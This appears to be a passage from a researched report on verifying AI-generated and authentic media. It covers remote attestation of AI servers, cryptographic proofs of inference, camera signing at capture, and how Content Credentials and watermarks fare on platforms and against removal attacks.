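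Someone connecting over the internet cannot see any of this, so remote attestation gives them a report, signed by the hardware, that identifies the running code.

### Attester, verifier and relying party

Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *RFC 9334*, define the roles in remote attestation for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. The three main roles in their architecture, known as RATS, are:

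- **Attester:** the machine whose state is in question. It produces evidence about its hardware and software.
- **Verifier:** the party that examines the evidence and issues a result.
- **Relying party:** the party that uses the result to make a decision, such as whether to accept a file as the output of a particular model.

The verifier needs information from two other parties. The chip's maker normally supplies a certificate showing that the attester's signing key belongs to a genuine chip. The software's developer can supply reference values, which are the hashes the verifier should expect.

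The evidence comes from hashing each program before it runs, which is called measurement. Code in the machine's read-only memory measures the program that loads the operating system. That program measures the core of the operating system, which can then measure an application. Each hash is recorded before the program starts, so an altered program cannot hide the change.

The attester then signs the measurements. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, write the basic report as

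σ = Sign(H(code), n)

where n is a random number that the verifier has just chosen. Without this fresh challenge, an operator could save a good report, replace the software and send the old report again. The verifier checks the signature and n, and compares H(code) with the reference value.

The result can reach the relying party in two ways. In what Birkholz and colleagues call the passport model, the attester gets the result from the verifier and can show it to any number of relying parties. In the background-check model, the attester gives its evidence to the relying party, which forwards it to the verifier. The passport model is better for files that pass between strangers, because the server may no longer exist when somebody checks the file.

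Few readers could assess the evidence themselves, so the system depends on competent verifiers and published reference values. A common format for these values was still a draft in early 2026, according to the IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts*.

An AI server usually needs two attestations, one for the processor and one for the GPU. The system in *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) combines them. Its start-up code checks the GPU's attestation and launches the model software only if the check succeeds. Users verify the start-up code and trust it to have checked the GPU.

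### One request from prompt to checked file

The generator that made the flooded-street picture could run on an attested server. The following steps simplify a design that Duddu and He tested on language models. M is the model's weights, x is the prompt and y is the finished file.

1. The server starts, and the TEE measures the serving code. This code loads the weights, computes H(M), and creates a pair of keys. The private key never leaves the TEE.
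2. A verifier sends a fresh random number n. The chip signs a report that contains H(code), H(M), the new public key and n.
3. The verifier follows the certificates from the chip's key to the chip's maker, confirms n, and compares both hashes with the reference values. If everything matches, it issues a result that links the public key to this code and model.
4. A user sends the prompt x, and the model produces the picture y.
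5. The serving code signs H(M), H(x) and H(y) together with its private key, and returns the signature with the picture.
6. A newspaper later receives the picture, the prompt and the signature. It hashes the picture and the prompt, tests the signature with the public key, and confirms that the verifier's result covers that key.

The separate key in step 1 saves time because getting a new report from the chip is slow. In one of Duddu and He's applications, a chip report for each result added 0.07% to 0.13% to the running time, while signatures from a key inside the TEE added 0.003% to 0.005%. Hashing the weights of models with 7 to 9 billion parameters took about a minute, but the server has to do this only once.

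*Where Did My Tokens Go?* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar arrangement to check customers' bills for AI services. Each signed record also includes hashes of the program's state before and after the request. A checker can use these hashes, together with a separate safeguard that tracks the latest state, to tell whether the operator has returned the program to an earlier state.

### What the signed record proves

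If the chip and the serving code are sound, the newspaper knows that this model, run by this code, produced this exact file from this exact prompt. Like a provider's log, the method works for computer code and other predictable text.

A provider can already sign its output without a TEE, as OpenAI and Anthropic do with Content Credentials. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, objects that a signed receipt is only a statement by the party whose honesty is in doubt. *AEX* (2026), which proposes signed receipts for AI services, accepts that they serve a more limited purpose. They identify who vouched for an output, while attestation identifies the code that ran.

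The provider's signature will often be enough to show that AI took part, since providers have little to gain from falsely claiming that their AI made a file. Attestation is more valuable when the choice of model matters, for example because a customer suspects the provider of substituting a cheaper one. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses attestation to show that an answer came from a model with a particular score on a safety test. The signed record links the model's hash, the prompt, the answer and the score.

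The record has several limits:

- **The same content may also exist elsewhere.** Thousands of people could answer "4" to "2 + 2 =", and all their answers have the same hash. A signed record proves that the model gave this answer once, but not that the "4" in a pupil's homework came from the model.
- **The model may have repeated human work.** A writer can paste in a paragraph and ask for it back unchanged, and the record will still name the model as the source. A checker with the prompt would notice this, but one who has only H(x) would not.
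- **Other machines leave no record.** Someone who generates a picture at home on an ordinary computer produces no attestation, so a missing attestation proves no more than any other missing signal.
- **Copies lose the proof.** Like a manifest's hard binding, the signature covers one exact file, so it fails after any edit, resizing or screenshot. Even an exact copy has no proof if the signature does not travel with it.

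A matching code hash is also of little use to a verifier who doesn't know what the code does. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, notes that the operator of secret code can prove that some program ran correctly, but not that the program is trustworthy. An auditor could inspect the code privately and publish an assessment linked to the code's hash. The survey suggests that a language model inside a TEE could do the inspection, so the code would not have to leave it.

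The hash of the weights raises a similar problem. Anyone can download an open-weight model and compute H(M), so outsiders can confirm which model a hash belongs to. For a closed model, they have to rely on the provider or an auditor. Attestation therefore suits open-weight models, whose watermarks fade with further training, but only when the person running the model chooses an attested server.

### The cost of running a model in a TEE

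Benchmarks differ on how much a TEE slows a model down. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) tested Llama 2 models on Intel processors and also measured NVIDIA's H100 GPU. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) tested two models on a single H100 for Mozilla. Asad and Grunseid, who work for the company Confidential.ai, used up to eight of NVIDIA's newer B200 GPUs.

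| Benchmark | Hardware | Cost of protection |
|---|---|---|
| *Confidential LLM Inference* | Intel processors | Under 10% less output per second; delays up to 20% longer |
| *Confidential LLM Inference* | H100 | 4–8% less output per second |
| Wang and colleagues | H100 | 15–17% less output per second; 22–28% longer wait for the first token |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200, well configured | About 1–3% less output per second |
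| Asad and Grunseid | B200, standard software | 30–40% less output per second |

Asad and Grunseid traced the slowdown to communication, since protection hardly affects the GPU's arithmetic. Sending one command to the GPU took 3.5 microseconds without protection and 15.7 with it, and a model may need nearly 200 commands for each step of generating text. In a simulation, protection made each step 2.4 times as long when the processor sent the commands one by one, but only 4% longer when it bundled them. Encrypting traffic between GPUs adds a separate delay that bundling does not remove.

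Better configuration might therefore have reduced the slowdown that Wang and colleagues measured, but they did not investigate its cause. *EnclaveX* (2026) found that the slowdown on NVIDIA's H200 also shrinks as the server handles more requests at once and longer prompts. The paper's own attestation system did not slow the model further.

Running a model in a TEE without GPU support is much more expensive. Schnabl and colleagues ran a compressed 8-billion-parameter Llama model in Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which use only the CPU. It generated 1.84 tokens per second and cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens. The same model cost $2.61 on an ordinary CPU, and an uncompressed version cost $0.12 on a GPU. Cost therefore rose about 22-fold between the GPU and the ordinary CPU, and the enclave slightly more than doubled it again.

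### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple uses attestation on a large scale in Private Cloud Compute (PCC), the servers that handle Apple Intelligence requests too demanding for the user's device. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* requires that staff have no privileged access that would let them bypass the privacy protections, even during a serious outage, and that an attacker be unable to single out a particular user's data.

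Apple has promised to publish the software for every production version of PCC (quoted in Willison, 2024). A user's device sends data only to servers that can attest to running publicly listed software. The list is an append-only log, so Apple cannot quietly remove or replace an entry. In RATS terms, the server is the attester, the user's device is the relying party and the log provides the reference values. Apple has also commissioned an independent audit of its controls over the system that prepares the servers.

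PCC shows that attestation can work in a consumer product, but it is meant to protect the request, not label the answer. The phone checks the server before sending anything. Someone who later receives the resulting picture took no part in that check and would need a signed record like the one in the worked example. Apple's signal for outsiders is the SynthID watermark.

The published software can also have undiscovered flaws, even when an attestation correctly identifies it. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that Apple awarded a researcher $150,000 for finding a flaw in PCC.

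### Physical attacks

In 2025, several research teams demonstrated attacks on leading server TEEs, including Intel's and AMD's, that require physical access to the machine. Some obtained keys used to sign attestation reports, which would let an attacker produce convincing reports for code that never ran in a TEE. Intel and AMD replied that these products are not designed to withstand such attacks.

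How much these attacks matter depends on whom the checker distrusts. They do not help someone who can reach the server only over the internet, but one reason to use attestation is to avoid relying on the server's operator, who has physical access to the machines. Birkholz and colleagues recognise this problem and note that a verifier may decide to trust only specific devices in secure places. The proof then depends partly on locks, guards and inspections, and if the operator provides those, the checker is relying on the operator again.

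### Reliance on chip makers

Every attestation also depends on the chip's maker. The verifier stores the maker's public key and accepts any chip the maker has certified. Anyone who obtained the matching private key could certify chips that don't exist, and a design fault could affect a whole generation of products. Song adds that the verifier must trust the maker's firmware and the chip's resistance to side channels, which leak information through such things as timing.

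Trusting a few large manufacturers may still be more reasonable than trusting every company that runs a model. Chip makers sell to many competing customers and would lose business if they issued false certificates. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same steps on several makers' hardware, so that each checker can choose which attestation to believe. But a single broken TEE could then leak the model or the test data.

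Many machines cannot provide attestation that verifiers will accept. Song notes that the GPU attestation used for AI models does not cover Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips. Older GPUs have no confidential mode, and verifiers will not trust a chip with an open design unless they accept its maker's key. *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (2026) offers a partial solution, in which an ordinary GPU does the heavy computation, but the processor still needs a TEE to check the results.

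This exclusion does little harm while attestation is optional. If platforms or courts came to expect it, even honest people with older or open hardware would be unable to provide it, and a few manufacturers would decide whose evidence counts.

### Cryptographic proofs of inference

A provider can avoid relying on chip makers by proving mathematically that it ran a model correctly. It first publishes a commitment to the weights, a short value that fixes them without revealing them. After running the model, it computes a proof that the output follows from the committed weights and the prompt. Anyone can check this proof without having the weights, and a "zero-knowledge" proof reveals nothing about them.

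Producing a cryptographic proof of inference takes far more computation than running the model. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) timed zkLLM, an established system, on Llama 2 7B and found that one proof took 388 seconds to produce and 2.4 seconds to check. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports that producing a proof for GPT-2, a small model from 2019, took between 104 and 526 seconds on an ordinary processor, depending on the version's size, for a text of only 16 tokens.

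Newer systems are much faster. *Sable* (2026) reports 0.48 to 0.75 picoseconds per parameter per token for a model with 32 billion parameters, or roughly 15 to 25 seconds for 1,000 tokens. A model less than half that size would need more than six minutes for the same number of tokens at the rate *Sable* gives for zkLLM. Part of the gain comes from a faster GPU. Sable also does not yet hide the model's weights, and a company with a closed model would need them hidden.

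Most of these systems prove a version of the model that calculates with whole numbers. Commercial services use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds differently, so the proven calculation can produce a different text from the one the user received. Song's FlashProve-Next checks the service's actual calculation instead, allowing for rounding, but it checks only random samples. If a share σ of the calculation is wrong, k samples will catch an error with probability

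1 − (1 − σ)^k

With σ at one half, 20 samples would miss the error less than once in a million times. Smaller values are much harder to catch, and FlashProve-Next's default settings guarantee detection only when σ is at least one half. A provider could therefore replace just under half of the words in every answer and still pass. That may be acceptable to a customer who wants to catch the use of a cheaper model, but it is a serious weakness in a proof of who or what wrote a text. Lowering the limit to one tenth makes a proof take about 6.6 times as much computation. Even at the default limit and with fewer samples, a proof for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds of GPU time.

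*Towards Verifiable AI* proposes a scheme that needs less computation and reveals the model's internal values along one path through the network. The provider takes about 6 milliseconds to commit to a calculation, and checking it takes about 12 milliseconds. However, the scheme assumes that different models' internal values can be told apart, and researchers have scrutinized this assumption for much less time than the usual cryptographic assumptions it replaces.

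A TEE that slows a model by a few percent is therefore the only one of these options that could practically give a large service a full guarantee for every answer. A provider could reserve cryptographic proofs for disputed files. Du and colleagues' system commits to the necessary data when it answers a request and computes the proof only if an auditor asks. In a test with eight requests, deferring the proof cut the protocol time before the user got a response from 1.2 seconds to 9 milliseconds. The provider then has to keep the data for as long as somebody might question the output.

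## Cameras, phones and recorders that sign at capture

The methods covered so far mostly mark what AI has made. Camera makers can instead sign what a sensor records, so that a genuine photograph of a flooded street comes with evidence that a camera took it. This doesn't need the cooperation of anyone who makes image generators.

Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, argued for signing at capture in a post about the trends he expected to shape the platform in 2026. Engadget's *Instagram chief* quotes his reasoning that platforms will get worse at identifying AI content as AI gets better at imitating reality, so "it will be more practical to fingerprint real media than fake media". He suggested that camera manufacturers sign the images, so by "fingerprint" he meant a signature, not a code looked up in a database. Engadget objects that he gave few details of how this would work at scale, and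 that the plan leaves the job to other companies instead of Instagram's owner, Meta. Signed photos would also help Instagram's users only if Instagram kept and displayed the signatures.

Young and colleagues expect synthetic media to outnumber authentic media eventually, and they consider "certifying reality itself" a priority. A signature also helps to rebut false claims that real media is AI-made. If officials dismiss a real photo this way, a detector can't settle the dispute because detectors make mistakes. Someone can also add to the confusion with an AI-made lookalike, which a detector would correctly classify as synthetic. Young and colleagues regard a digital signature on the original as the only trustworthy protection against such claims.

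The idea predates today's image generators. In *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, Gregory (2026) recalls that the human rights organisation WITNESS and its partner, the Guardian Project, began building tools for trustworthy capture about fifteen years ago, after people dismissed real footage from places such as Syria as fake. The two groups argued then that every camera should have an "Eyewitness Mode".

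### From the shutter to the signature on a Pixel 10

On Google's Pixel 10 phones, the built-in camera app attaches Content Credentials to every JPEG photo it takes. The parts that Lynch and Hanna describe fit together roughly as follows:

1. The phone starts. Its main processor, the Tensor G5, begins a chain of checks that runs from power-on up to the operating system.
2. The camera app has the Titan M2 security chip create a pair of keys. The private key stays in the chip, which has a certification for strong resistance to extraction and tampering.
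3. Google's certificate authority examines the hardware's evidence about the phone, its software and the app, and confirms that the chip created the key. It then issues a certificate, which the phone uses for one photo only.
4. The user presses the shutter. The app produces the JPEG and a manifest with a description that suits the capture mode, and the chip signs.
5. The phone adds a signed time-stamp from a secure clock, separate from the one the user can change.

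Phones and cameras normally get their timestamps over the internet, which is impossible where there is no signal. The Pixel's secure clock synchronises with a trusted source while the phone is online and keeps running offline as long as the phone stays switched on, so someone photographing a flood after the mobile network has failed can still get a trusted timestamp. If the battery runs out, the phone presumably has to reconnect before its clock is reliable again.

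Other devices can sign offline and add the time-stamp later. C2PA allows this at any point before the certificate expires. The manifest then remains valid, but the time-stamp proves only that the photo existed by the later date.

Young and colleagues describe an attack in which someone changes the date in a photo's unsigned metadata to present an old disaster as a new one. A time-stamp from the day of capture would expose the change if it were still attached to the photo.

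### Assurance levels

The C2PA conformance programme, which has two assurance levels so far, assigns one to each product that creates credentials. According to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *C2PA conformance program*, the level indicates how confident a checker can be that the product's signed statements reflect its intended behaviour.

*A Guide to Content Authenticity Solutions*, from SSL.com, which sells the certificates, gives the simplest account of how the levels differ. Level 1 covers products that keep the signing key in software, such as editing tools and cloud services. Level 2 requires dedicated hardware to protect the key.

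Storing the key in a chip is only part of Level 2. Lynch and Hanna write that a product also needs hard-to-forge evidence of its condition, and that this evidence must ultimately come from the hardware. On the Pixel, Google's certificate authority examines this evidence in step 3. C2PA's security requirements also cover the environment in which the product signs and the protection of the content and assertions on their way to being signed.

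The certificate authority writes the level into each certificate, so a checker can read it. C2PA sets a product's maximum level based on its design, but the authority also considers the state of the individual device when it issues the certificate. A phone with outdated software could therefore receive a lower level than the maximum for its model.

The Pixel 10 was the first device to reach Level 2, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Raising the bar for trust*. A high level makes forgery harder but not impossible. Buchanan (2026) published an AI-generated image in *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality* that a public checking site accepted as an unedited photo from the Pixel Camera app. Google says it is working with C2PA on further levels that would move the protection deeper into the hardware.

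### The size of the conformance programme

By 14 May 2026, 54 products from 31 companies had passed. C2PA reports that more than 120 other companies had expressed interest and that applicants had to queue. It expects the number of products to increase drastically. Its Conformance Explorer website shows the current list.

The count of 54 overstates the number of signing cameras because the programme also assesses software that only reads credentials. But the count leaves out cameras that use the standard and haven't gone through the programme.

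Some early products have certificates from an interim trust list, which C2PA froze on 1 January 2026. These certificates work until they expire, and anything signed with them while they are in force will remain valid under the older trust rules. C2PA encourages checkers to show such credentials differently from those made under the new programme. A checker may therefore show a genuine photo from an early signing camera with more caveats than one from a newer device.

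### Conventional cameras without a connection

Young and colleagues found that credentials added by a conventional offline device, such as a camera or recorder, cannot support high confidence. As with PCs, the signature can be valid while the signed statements are false. An attacker may have the camera for months and can try to alter its software or feed it a different picture. Young and colleagues conclude that cameras need secure enclaves, a kind of TEE, before people can rely on their credentials.

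Unlike conventional devices, the Pixel 10 has protected hardware and a way to prove its condition. Buchanan's image suggests that such hardware is not enough, since a forger may still be able to replace the picture before the chip signs it.

### Signing inside the sensor

One response is to sign earlier. In September 2026, Apple (2026) introduced Reference Image, which relies on a new sensor in the main camera of its iPhone 18 Pro models. The sensor signs the picture before the phone's software receives it.

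Gregory, whom Apple briefed before the launch, explains the design. Each sensor generates its own key pair in the factory and never releases the private key, and Apple certifies the public key. When the user selects Reference mode, the camera restarts in a strict state in which it doesn't alter the pixels. The sensor signs the raw data together with the earliest time it could have taken the photo. The phone's security chip signs details that come from software, such as zoom and exposure. A time-stamp soon afterwards sets the latest possible time. If the phone is offline, it collects this time-stamp when it can, so the range of possible times may be wider. The Pixel's clock, by contrast, gives a single time immediately.

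The user can decide later whether to turn the signed data into a picture. If they choose to, the phone sends the data to Private Cloud Compute, Apple's attested servers. The servers check the signature, confirm that the sensor and the phone belong together, and apply only the processing needed to make the picture viewable. They then sign the result on Apple's behalf. The user keeps this signed reference image for comparison, along with an ordinary photo they can edit freely. If they erase a shop sign from the ordinary photo, it remains visible in the reference image.

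Early signing also helps show whether the AI built into phone cameras changed a picture. The Pixel signs the finished JPEG, after the phone has processed it, so a valid signature is meant to show that the camera app made the picture, and any information about AI has to come from the manifest. Apple's sensor signs before any such processing, and the servers add very little, so a reference image is much better evidence that AI did not change the scene.

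The disadvantage is more reliance on one company. Apple makes the sensor, runs the servers and signs the result, and InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) describes the design as moving trust away from C2PA. Gregory says Apple has promised viewers from other companies. Independent researchers have also had only a few months to look for weaknesses, whereas Buchanan's work on the Pixel appeared almost a year after Google described its system.

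### Devices that sign

Makers differ in how much they ask of the photographer.

| Maker | Devices | How a picture gets its signature |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Pixel 10 phones | The camera app signs every JPEG |
| Apple | iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max | The user selects Reference mode and later develops the image |
| Leica | M11-P | A dedicated chip in the camera adds credentials |
| Sony | Supported still cameras | The photographer signs up for a Sony service |
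| Sony | PXW-Z300 video camera | The camera supports credentials for video |
| Nikon | Z6III | The owner requests a certificate; Nikon suspended the service in September 2025 |
| Canon | EOS R1 and EOS R5 Mark II | The camera supports C2PA |

Leica's method requires the least effort from camera owners. Leica builds a chip into the camera, while Sony requires owners to buy a licence and Nikon has them request a certificate through an online account, according to the photography site The Phoblographer. These extra steps probably don't deter news agencies, but many casual photographers will never take them. Apple's Reference Image is also optional, according to MacRumors' *iPhone 18 Pro Introduces 'Apple Reference Image' to Verify Photo Authenticity* (2026).

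SSL.com lists Samsung as an adopter of Content Credentials, and 01net's *SoundPatrol completes C2PA validator product conformance* names Xiaomi as a company with a conforming product. This does not show that either company's phones sign ordinary photographs, because a phone maker could apply credentials only to AI edits.

Video and sound have less support than photographs. As of December 2026, Sony's service for photographers covers JPEG and RAW stills but not video. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *The State of Content Authenticity in 2026* names the PXW-Z300 as a camera that brings credentials to professional video. The standard supports common audio formats, including WAV and MP3, so a recorder could sign an interview much as a camera signs a photo. The press release that mentions Xiaomi describes audio provenance as still moving from theory to practical use, and it is unclear whether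 any dedicated voice recorder on sale signs its recordings.

### The Nikon Z6III

On 27 August 2025, Nikon released a firmware update that made the Z6III its first product able to sign photos under the C2PA standard. Nikon intended the signing service mainly for media organisations and creators who need a high level of trust. It confirmed a fault eight days after the release.

The photographer Adam Horshack had discovered the flaw. He first got valid credentials for a picture taken with a camera that had no certificate. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reports that he later got his Z6III to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an aeroplane. The signed file contained an exact digital copy of the AI image, not a photograph of it on a screen. The credentials therefore presented the image as a camera picture, although the camera's sensor had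 never recorded it.

Nikon suspended the service, which stopped owners from installing new certificates. Cameras that already had one could keep signing images until they next connected to Nikon's online service. Nikon then announced that it would invalidate every certificate it had issued between the launch and the suspension. It told owners that the credentials on their images "cannot be used as proof of provenance". It is unclear whether the service has resumed.

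Some checking sites still accepted the false pictures. C2PA software can look up whether an authority has revoked a certificate, but the available checking tools didn't do so by default. When Horshack switched the lookup on, his pictures failed, as they should. He then asked the developers of c2patool, an open-source checker, to turn the lookup on by default. heise online's *Photo news* agreed with PetaPixel that Nikon could not solve the problem alone.

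### What revocation can repair

After a certificate is revoked, an up-to-date checker rejects every picture signed with it, including false ones that nobody has noticed. This gives revocation a great advantage over hunting for false pictures one by one. But it works only if the checker looks for the revocation, and it cannot undo what people have already concluded from a false picture.

Revocation also can't separate honest photographs from false ones. If a journalist photographed a real flood with a Z6III in the first days of September 2025, the revocation made that photograph's credentials as worthless as those of the flying pug. Signing the photograph again would prove only that the file existed on the new date, so the journalist would have to rely on other evidence, such as the original raw file, neighbouring shots or witnesses.

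C2PA recommends storing a certificate's status in the manifest, so that anyone checking later can see that the certificate was valid at signing. This doesn't help if a fault is discovered after signing. A status record from the end of August 2025 would have correctly shown a valid certificate for both genuine and false pictures, because Nikon had not yet revoked any certificates. Checkers therefore also need current status information.

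More precise revocation can limit the loss. Apple can revoke the images from a single sensor if a series of them departs too far from what its sensors should physically produce, so a forger who compromises one phone would not invalidate everyone else's photos. But the Z6III's problem was in firmware that all the cameras shared, so separate certificates for each camera would not have shown which pictures to keep.

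### Photographing a screen

A forger can get a valid signature on a misleading picture without defeating any of this protection by photographing a screen that shows an AI-generated picture, as in the flooded-street example. Signing inside the sensor doesn't prevent this, because light from the screen did reach the sensor. InfoQ reports that developers raised this objection after Apple published the design of Reference Image.

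Depth information partly solves this problem, because a screen is flat while a street contains objects at many distances. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* states that its 3D technology can verify that a camera captured a real, three-dimensional subject rather than an image on a screen.

It is unclear how often Sony's check succeeds. To judge this, outsiders would need to know what share of photographed screens it catches and what share of genuine scenes it wrongly treats as flat, ideally for several kinds of scene. A flat result is a reason to look more closely but does not prove deception, because posters, paintings and documents are flat, and a scene in which everything is far away shows little difference in depth. People can also stage a scene with real depth, which the check would not reveal.

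As an additional fraud check, Apple uses an AI model to score whether the raw data have the physical characteristics of its sensors. Gregory notes that Apple's technical paper doesn't specify whether this check also looks for photographed screens, which specialised capture apps have done for some time. Apple keeps the model's workings private to make it harder to evade. This is defensible, as Gregory says, but it makes the model's errors hard for outsiders to measure. The score is a probability, so even a valid signature leaves some uncertainty about the scene in front of the lens.

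### Honest footage without a signature

Most devices already in use will never sign anything at the higher level of security. Reference Image needs a sensor that older iPhones don't have, and Lynch and Hanna explain that mobile apps can reach Level 2 only on phones with the necessary chip features. California's planned duty on device makers applies only to devices produced from 2028. Much genuine footage will therefore remain unsigned for years, especially footage from people who cannot afford a new phone.

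Critics fear that viewers will begin to doubt this footage. The World Privacy Forum warns that the absence of C2PA metadata alone can lower trust in a file. SSL.com makes a similar prediction as a sales argument, saying that "content without credentials will be presumed to be untrustworthy". Young and colleagues also think people may grow more sceptical of unsigned media as signed media becomes common.

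Supporters of signing can reply that people dismissed genuine footage long before cameras signed anything, as Gregory's account of Syria shows. A witness with a signing phone can now answer such denials better. But signing could leave a witness with an old phone worse off, because a government could cite the missing signature as a reason to reject the recording, even though its absence proves nothing.

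How much honest witnesses lose out depends partly on how platforms present unsigned files, and Young and colleagues call for research on this. They also want secure capture to be widely available, including in places with unreliable internet access. Default settings matter too, because the Pixel signs photos by default, while an iPhone owner has to choose Reference mode before taking the picture. A bystander who suddenly sees something important may not stop to do that, and the photo will then be unsigned.

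## What survives uploading, screenshots and editing

Most people see a picture only after a platform has processed it, and other users may have copied or edited it too. Suppose the generator that made the flooded-street picture signed it with Content Credentials and hid a watermark in its pixels. If the picture is then uploaded, screenshotted and retouched with AI, the upload will probably remove the Content Credentials manifest, but the watermark may last until the retouching.

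### From upload to AI retouching

Many platforms discard attached metadata, including manifests. If a platform keeps the manifest but compresses the picture, the hash no longer matches the file. The platform could avoid this by validating the original on arrival and then signing a new manifest for the compressed copy. Young and colleagues suggest that platforms explore adding manifests when they transform uploaded media.

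A screenshot is a new file and has no manifest. Saving a file can also remove the manifest, depending on how it is saved. The Decoder's *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos* reports that a video from OpenAI's generator Sora kept its manifest when the user downloaded it with Sora's own button, but lost it when the user saved it from the browser's menu.

Watermarks survive this kind of handling much better. In *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026) used Meta's Pixel Seal method to put a 256-bit mark in 500 AI-generated images. They then processed each image in three ways and counted how many bits the detector still read correctly.

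| Processing | Worst result among 500 images |
|---|---|
| None | 97.3% of bits correct |
| JPEG compression at quality 80 | 97.3% |
| 10% crop, enlarged to the original size | 90.2% |
| Simulated screenshot | 90.6% |

The detector reports a mark if more than 192 of the 256 bits (75%) match. An unmarked picture should match about 128 by chance, with a standard deviation of 8, so the threshold is eight standard deviations above chance. Every processed image exceeded the threshold. The "screenshot" was a simulation that shrank the picture, compressed it and enlarged it again. A real screenshot may also include part of the app around the picture.

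*WARP* (Abud, Yakushev and colleagues, 2026) compared 32 image watermarks under 34 kinds of change, from compression to deliberate attacks. Many modern watermarks tolerated moderate compression, blurring, changes in brightness and small crops. Many otherwise robust watermarks failed when the picture was rotated by anything other than a right angle, so straightening a crooked horizon could remove a watermark by accident.

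The effect of AI retouching on a watermark depends on how much of the picture the tool redraws. Erasing a shop sign leaves most pixels unchanged, so the watermark probably survives. But when Abud and colleagues had an AI model regenerate whole pictures, the new pixels largely replaced the ones that carried the watermark. Watermarks added to finished pictures, as SynthID is, did worst. Some watermarks added while the generator makes the picture held up much better, but nobody can add those to existing photographs.

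A retouching tool may also add its own mark. Google, OpenAI and Apple all use SynthID, so a picture from ChatGPT could get a second SynthID mark in Apple's Photos app. In the WARP tests, a second mark from the same method usually erased the first, unless the two used different secret keys. It is unclear how a second SynthID mark would affect the first. If it erased the first, the picture would still carry an AI mark, but a checker might no longer be able to tell which generator made it.

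| Change to the file | Attached manifest | Watermark | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform removes only the metadata | Lost | Readable | Matches |
| Compression or resizing | Hash fails, even if the manifest remains | Usually readable | Usually matches |
| Screenshot | Lost | Often readable | Matches if the picture fills most of the frame |
| Small AI retouch | New manifest if the tool supports it; otherwise lost or invalid | Probably readable | Often matches |
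| AI regeneration of the whole picture | Lost, unless the tool records it | Often destroyed | Uncertain |

### Platforms that keep or show credentials

For The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), reporters made one video with Sora, confirmed that it had Content Credentials, and posted it on eight platforms with the default settings. All eight removed the credentials. Only YouTube disclosed that the video was not real, in a description that viewers had to open. The notice read "Altered or synthetic content" and did not mention AI.

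Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, ran a larger test in the same month, which is better evidence of how often platforms fail than a single video. It published 516 posts with AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, and the platforms correctly labelled 169 (33%). Pinterest did best, at 55%. TikTok labelled videos from its own AI tool but no others.

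Indicator repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools, and found that every platform except Instagram had improved (*AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*). IPTC, the press industry's standards body for photo metadata, attributed many of the differences between platforms to the kind of metadata each seemed to read (*AI disclosure on social media*).

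| Platform | Share labelled, March 2026 | Metadata the platform seemed to read |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | Content Credentials, but not IPTC fields |
| Pinterest | 67% | IPTC fields, and Content Credentials from OpenAI but not Google |
| YouTube | About 50% | Content Credentials from OpenAI, but not IPTC fields |
| TikTok | About a third | Not IPTC fields |
| Instagram | 15 of 105 images | IPTC fields, but not Content Credentials |

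Meta's generator marked its images as AI-made in an unsigned IPTC metadata field, while Google and OpenAI put the same information in signed manifests, each following a different version of the C2PA standard. An image could therefore have an accurate record and still get no label, because the platform was checking for a different kind. IPTC recommends that generators use both kinds, which would produce more labels, but the unsigned field is easy to falsify.

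Young and colleagues found similar differences with one signed image in February 2026. LinkedIn displayed the image's credentials automatically. Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube showed an AI label only after the user declared that the image was AI-made.

A platform may find the credentials and still show no label. Andy Parsons of Adobe, who helps lead the work on C2PA, told Indicator that many platforms read the data but sometimes use it only internally. This helps viewers little, because if a platform reads the manifest and then deletes it, nobody else can check it. It is unclear how much labelling has improved since March. From January 2027, the law will require large platforms in California to detect and show such data.

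A watermark that survives the upload still needs a working detector. In August 2026, the publication Indicator and the human rights organisation WITNESS looked for public detectors from 13 providers (*AI generators are now required to offer detection tools*). Seven seemed to have none. In 243 tests, only one of the other six providers had a detector that recognised every image from its own generator. In a much smaller test, NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources, removed watermarks (presumably the visible ones) from five images made with Google's generator. Gemini still identified all five as AI-made.

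### Deliberate removal

Marks that survive ordinary handling may not survive deliberate attempts to remove them. *First-Place Solution to NeurIPS 2024 Invisible Watermark Removal Challenge* (2025) describes Erasing the Invisible, a competition hosted by the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2024. Participants received 300 watermarked images in each of two tracks. In one track they knew the watermarking method but not its settings, and in the other they knew neither. The organisers counted how many images a detector could still identify as watermarked at a false positive rate of 0.1%, and also scored image quality.

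Young and colleagues cite the winning entry as evidence that near-perfect removal is possible with little loss of quality. *Watermark Overwriting Attack on StegaStamp algorithm* (2025) reports that even the fifth-placed team, out of 65 participants, removed the mark from all 150 of its test images.

The competition used watermarks that are now several years old, but newer ones are still vulnerable. None of the 32 methods in the WARP tests resisted every kind of attack. *MarkNull* (2026) tested SynthID on 20 images from Google's Imagen 3 generator, using Gemini to check for the mark. SynthID withstood one kind of attack and failed against more advanced ones. The sample is too small to estimate how often removal would succeed, but the result matters because several large companies now depend on SynthID.

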